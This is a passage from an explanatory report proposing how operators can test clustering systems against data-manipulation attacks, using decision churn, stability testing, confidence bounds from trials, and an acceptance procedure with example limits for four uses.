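| All four uses | Commission guidelines | Not binding | None; they help classify systems | Any limit on changes in cluster membership |

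## What tests should a deployment pass?

Before relying on a clustering system, an operator should show that an attacker with a stated budget can't change more decisions than the operator can accept. The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit, so operators have to choose their own (see "What do laws and safety standards require?"). Published research includes a formula for counting changed decisions, ways to test whether groups are stable, and a model of the attacker. How this section combines them, and the limits it suggests for the four uses, are a proposal that still needs testing on live systems.

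### Decision churn

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a measure of how much a classifier's predictions change after retraining. The company runs the old and new models on the same records and calculates the share whose predictions differ. Accuracy is a poor guide to this share. A model that is 90% accurate and one that is 91% accurate may disagree on only 1% of records, or on as many as 19% if they make their mistakes on different records.

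For attacks on clustering, the measure should count changed decisions instead of changed cluster numbers, leave out the records the attacker controls, and use the worst attack the budget allows. These adaptations are part of the proposal. Decision churn at budget b is then the largest value, over all attacks within b, of

(unaltered records whose decision changes) / (all unaltered records).

The most damaging attack doesn't always make the largest change allowed. When Zheng and Li subtracted 6.45 from the petal widths of five iris flowers, 52 of the 100 flowers changed labels. Subtracting 7.97 changed the labels of only 40.

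The operator can measure churn by clustering the same month's data twice, once with the attack and once without. Real changes in customer behaviour then affect both results equally.

Two attacks can have the same NMI but different consequences, and churn measures that difference. Suppose a lender sorts 300 customers into three groups of 100. Groups A and B pay the same interest rate, and group C pays more. One attack moves ten customers from A to B, and another moves ten from A to C. The NMI between the old and new groups is 0.90 in both cases, but churn is zero for the first attack, which changes no one's rate, and 3.3% for the second, which raises the rate for ten customers.

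Counting changed pairs, as Biggio and colleagues' damage score does, has a different drawback, which is that the count can be the same for different numbers of moved records. Zheng and Li show that moving s of n records from one cluster to another changes s(n − s) pairs. If four of five records share a cluster and the fifth is alone, moving either two or three of the four to the fifth record's cluster changes six pairs.

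### What 3% churn costs

Suppose a shop has 100,000 accounts, and an attacker controls 500 of them. The attack changes the decisions for 3% of the other 99,500 customers, which results in 2,985 wrong decisions. If each one costs the shop €4 on average, the shop loses €11,940 per refit. A shop that can afford to lose only €2,000 per refit can tolerate changed decisions for about 0.5% of those customers. This system would fail the test because 3% is about six times that limit.

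The shop should also calculate churn for each segment, because an overall figure can hide harm concentrated in one of them. If all 2,985 affected customers belong to a segment of 5,000, the attack has changed the decisions for about 60% of that segment.

Churn also doesn't measure attacks that change only decisions about the attacker's own records. If the model is frozen, Dan can get his coupon without affecting anyone else, so churn is zero. Testers should separately count how often attackers get the decision they want for records they control.

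The operator must also check that the groups are useful, for instance by testing whether coupons sent by segment earn more than coupons sent at random. Low churn alone doesn't show that the groups are useful, because a system that sends everyone the same offer has no churn either.

### How much groups change without an attack

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured ordinary churn in classifiers that predict the properties of chemicals and materials. They trained models on random resamples of the same data and compared them in pairs. Across nine datasets, two models differed in accuracy by an average of only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases. Averaging several models, each trained on its own resample, cut this disagreement by 40% to 54%.

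If a shop's ordinary refits change more decisions than its limit allows, the system fails before anyone attacks it.

Researchers use a similar method, called stability testing, for clustering. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the general procedure:

1. Make many versions of the dataset, for example by drawing random subsets or adding random noise.
2. Cluster each version with the same settings.
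3. Compare the groupings in pairs, using the records they have in common.
4. Average the differences. A low average means the clustering is stable.

One way to measure the difference between two groupings is to renumber the clusters so that they match as closely as possible, then calculate the share of records whose cluster numbers still differ. If Gita is the only one of seven records to change cluster, the difference is one in seven.

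*Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (Wycik, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that scores the stability of the whole grouping, each cluster and each record. The software also tests whether the groups carry over to other data. It clusters one subset of the records, trains a classifier to recognize the resulting groups, and compares the classifier's predictions for the remaining records with a fresh clustering of those records.

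Scoring individual records can show which decisions to review. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test cases by how much the predictions changed after one extra training run. Reviewing the top 30% caught between 58% and 100% of the changed labels. If this also works for clustering, one extra refit could identify many of the customers whose segment is doubtful.

### Stable groups can be meaningless

Von Luxburg considers it clear that nobody should use a completely unstable clustering. But a stable one isn't necessarily right. Wycik and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient, because simple groupings are often very stable without being informative.

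*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, by Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, makes the main theoretical criticism of stability tests. It proves that an algorithm that finds the best grouping by its own measure becomes stable as the dataset grows if that best grouping is unique, whether or not it reflects real groups.

For example, suppose customers' monthly spending is spread evenly between $0 and $100. There are no natural groups, but k-means with four clusters will always put the borders close to $25, $50 and $75. With enough customers, this arbitrary division gets an almost perfect stability score.

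In another of their examples, the data form two equally large blocks, one from 0 to 4 and the other from 12 to 16. With three clusters, k-means has to split one block, and both choices are equally good, so the result is unstable. If one block contains slightly more records, splitting it becomes the single best answer, and the result is stable even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

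Von Luxburg later argued that this criticism depends partly on assuming that the algorithm always finds the best grouping. In practice, k-means can settle on different suboptimal groupings from run to run, especially when the analyst asks for too many clusters, so instability can be a sign of too many clusters. With too few, the result may be stable or unstable.

Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) have less confidence in random subsets as a test in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*. Analysts usually try many starting points and keep the best run, which removes most of the variation caused by the starting point. On a large dataset, different random subsets then give nearly the same groups, whether or not the groups are real. Mourer and colleagues recommend adding noise to the data instead, and checking that no cluster can be divided into stable parts.

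Another check is to run the same analysis on simulated data without any groups. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, did this with consensus clustering, the general approach behind the SENECA sepsis phenotypes. Although the data formed a single cloud, the stability score kept improving as the number of clusters rose and was best at ten, the highest number tested.

John and colleagues then compared seven published disease datasets with simulated data that had the same correlations but no groups. Two of the published datasets, on lupus and breast cancer, showed no significant evidence of groups, although each original study had reported seven subtypes. The data in these two cases are compatible with there being no subtypes, though this doesn't prove that the reported ones are false.

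Stability is also an unreliable guide to how many records lie near a border, where spill-over is easiest. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that a very unstable clustering must have many records near its borders, at least for large datasets, but a stable clustering can have them too. Ben-David and von Luxburg also found that stability measured on a limited dataset can't be guaranteed to reflect the true stability without strong assumptions about the data.

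### Random tests and deliberate attacks

Biggio and colleagues warn that results on stability don't carry over directly to attacks, because an attacker's changes aren't random. They suggest that a stable clustering is secure against some untargeted changes, such as random noise.

In one test, researchers added 20 records to 80 artificial points in four clusters. When they placed the records at random, the average split score was 1.15, where 1 means that no cluster broke up. With their best bridging attack, it was 3.85. They also note that having many features can protect a clustering against random records while making it much more vulnerable to carefully placed ones.

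Random tests can miss a weakness. In the earlier example of a shop that uses single-linkage clustering, a false customer who spends between $4.50 and $5.50 bridges the gap between the two groups. If a tester tries random amounts between $0 and $1,000, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in that range, so a hundred attempts would all miss it about 90% of the time.

The more trials a deployment passes without a failure, the lower the upper limit on its failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 3,000, this is about 5%, so a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials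 without a failure.

This result covers only the conditions the tester sampled. Suppose the 3,000 random amounts all missed the gap in the shop. The tester could correctly report a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 for random amounts, but an attacker who knew about the gap would still succeed on the first attempt.

The trials must also be independent. A vehicle scanner that makes ten scans a second records 3,000 scans in five minutes, but they all show much the same scene. If a test uses scans from 30 drives, and scans from the same drive always succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 trials. If none of them fails, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

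A shop that refits every month would need 250 years to collect 3,000 real refits, so it has to simulate them. The result then also depends on how realistic the simulated data are.

### What searches and proofs can show

To test for deliberate attacks, the operator has to search for harmful changes. If a search finds an attack that causes 3% churn, the worst possible churn is at least 3%. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the system is safe.

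A search for the most damaging attack can miss it even when the attacker has only one number to choose. Zheng and Li looked for the most damaging amount to add to selected records, first by trying the permitted amounts in small steps and then by using a standard optimization program. The attack found by the optimization program scored lower on their damage measure than the one found in small steps, by 10% on data about iris flowers and 17% on data about wheat kernels. A real attacker may choose several values for each of hundreds of records, which makes it impossible to try every combination.

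A proof can set an upper limit on churn. With frozen k-means centroids, the operator can use each customer's certificate to count how many customers an attacker could move to another cluster. If a proof rules out churn above 5% and a search has found 3%, the worst-case churn is between 3% and 5%.

Zheng and Li acknowledge that practical datasets may not meet the assumptions behind their guarantee for convex clustering. If a dataset doesn't meet them, the groups may still stay the same, but the operator has no guarantee that they will.

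### An acceptance procedure

An operator could combine these methods as follows:

1. *State the attacker and the budget.* Biggio and colleagues' four headings (goal, knowledge, capability and strategy) provide a starting point. A shop might assume that a competitor controls 500 accounts and has a leaked copy of its customer table.
2. *Attack the whole system.* Include the data checks, the clustering and the rules that turn groups into decisions. Tell the testers how every defence works, and have them try several kinds of attack, including kinds the defences weren't designed for.
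3. *Measure decisions.* Record churn overall and for each group, and how often attackers get the decision they want for their own records. Measure ordinary churn for comparison.
4. *Set the limit from the cost of harm.* Do this before the test, so that nobody can adjust the limit to fit the result. Set separate limits for errors with very different costs, such as missing a pedestrian and stopping for nothing.
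5. *Allow "no group" as an answer.* The system can decline to classify a record near a border. An attacker may try to push honest customers into this category, so a move to "no group" counts towards churn if it changes how the system treats the customer.
6. *Provide a fallback, and attack that too.* If a vehicle stops whenever its scanner seems unreliable, someone who wants to block a road only has to make the scanner seem unreliable.
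7. *Retest after each refit.* A pass applies only to the groups that the operator tested. Repeat the old attacks, search for new ones, and keep using the previous model until the new one passes (see "Which general defences protect clustering?").

The table applies this procedure to the four uses. The budgets and limits are examples, and an operator should replace them with figures based on its own costs.

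| Use | Attack to test | Limit | Reason for the limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons | 500 false accounts among 100,000 | At most 0.5% churn per refit | At €4 per wrong decision, the loss stays below about €2,000 | Keep the last trusted segments |
| Disease subtypes that guide treatment | One false but believable laboratory value; misleading records from one hospital | No treatment may depend on a single unconfirmed value, and no subtype on one hospital's records | A wrong treatment can cause serious harm | Report "no subtype" and give the usual care |
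| Industrial monitoring | One sensor under the attacker's control for 30 days | The detector must still flag every reading on a fixed list of dangerous ones; at most one extra false alarm a week | A missed alarm can damage the plant or injure someone, and operators may switch off a detector that raises too many false alarms | Use fixed alarm limits that never adapt, and have an operator check the machine |
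| Vehicle perception | Laser jamming and thousands of false points | No missed pedestrians in 3,000 independent encounters; at most 30 unnecessary stops | A missed pedestrian can die, while an unnecessary stop is usually less harmful | Slow down, rely on other sensors, and stop if necessary |

A hospital that uses frozen centroids to assign disease subtypes can check the first limit by calculating, for each patient, whether changing any one value within a believable range would change the subtype. If it would, and the subtype would affect treatment, the hospital repeats the test or reports "no subtype". If this leaves many patients without a subtype, that suggests the subtypes aren't ready to guide treatment. Checking the limit on each hospital's influence requires refitting without that hospital's records. Replication elsewhere is a stronger check, and the SENECA phenotypes replicated poorly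 (see "Could manipulated data change a disease subtype or a patient's treatment?").

The industrial test needs dangerous readings that the attacker can't influence. If engineers take them from the archive that trained the detector, an attacker who altered the archive may have altered those readings too. Safety limits from the machine's manufacturer would be a better source.

Meeting the vehicle limit is only a first step. A vehicle that misses no pedestrians in 3,000 encounters could still miss almost one in 1,000 under the same kinds of attack. At that rate, a fleet that met 100,000 pedestrians under such attacks would miss nearly 100 of them. Running millions of physical tests with lasers is impractical, so a manufacturer would also need simulations, a targeted search for failures, and other sensors that can detect a pedestrian when the scanner fails.
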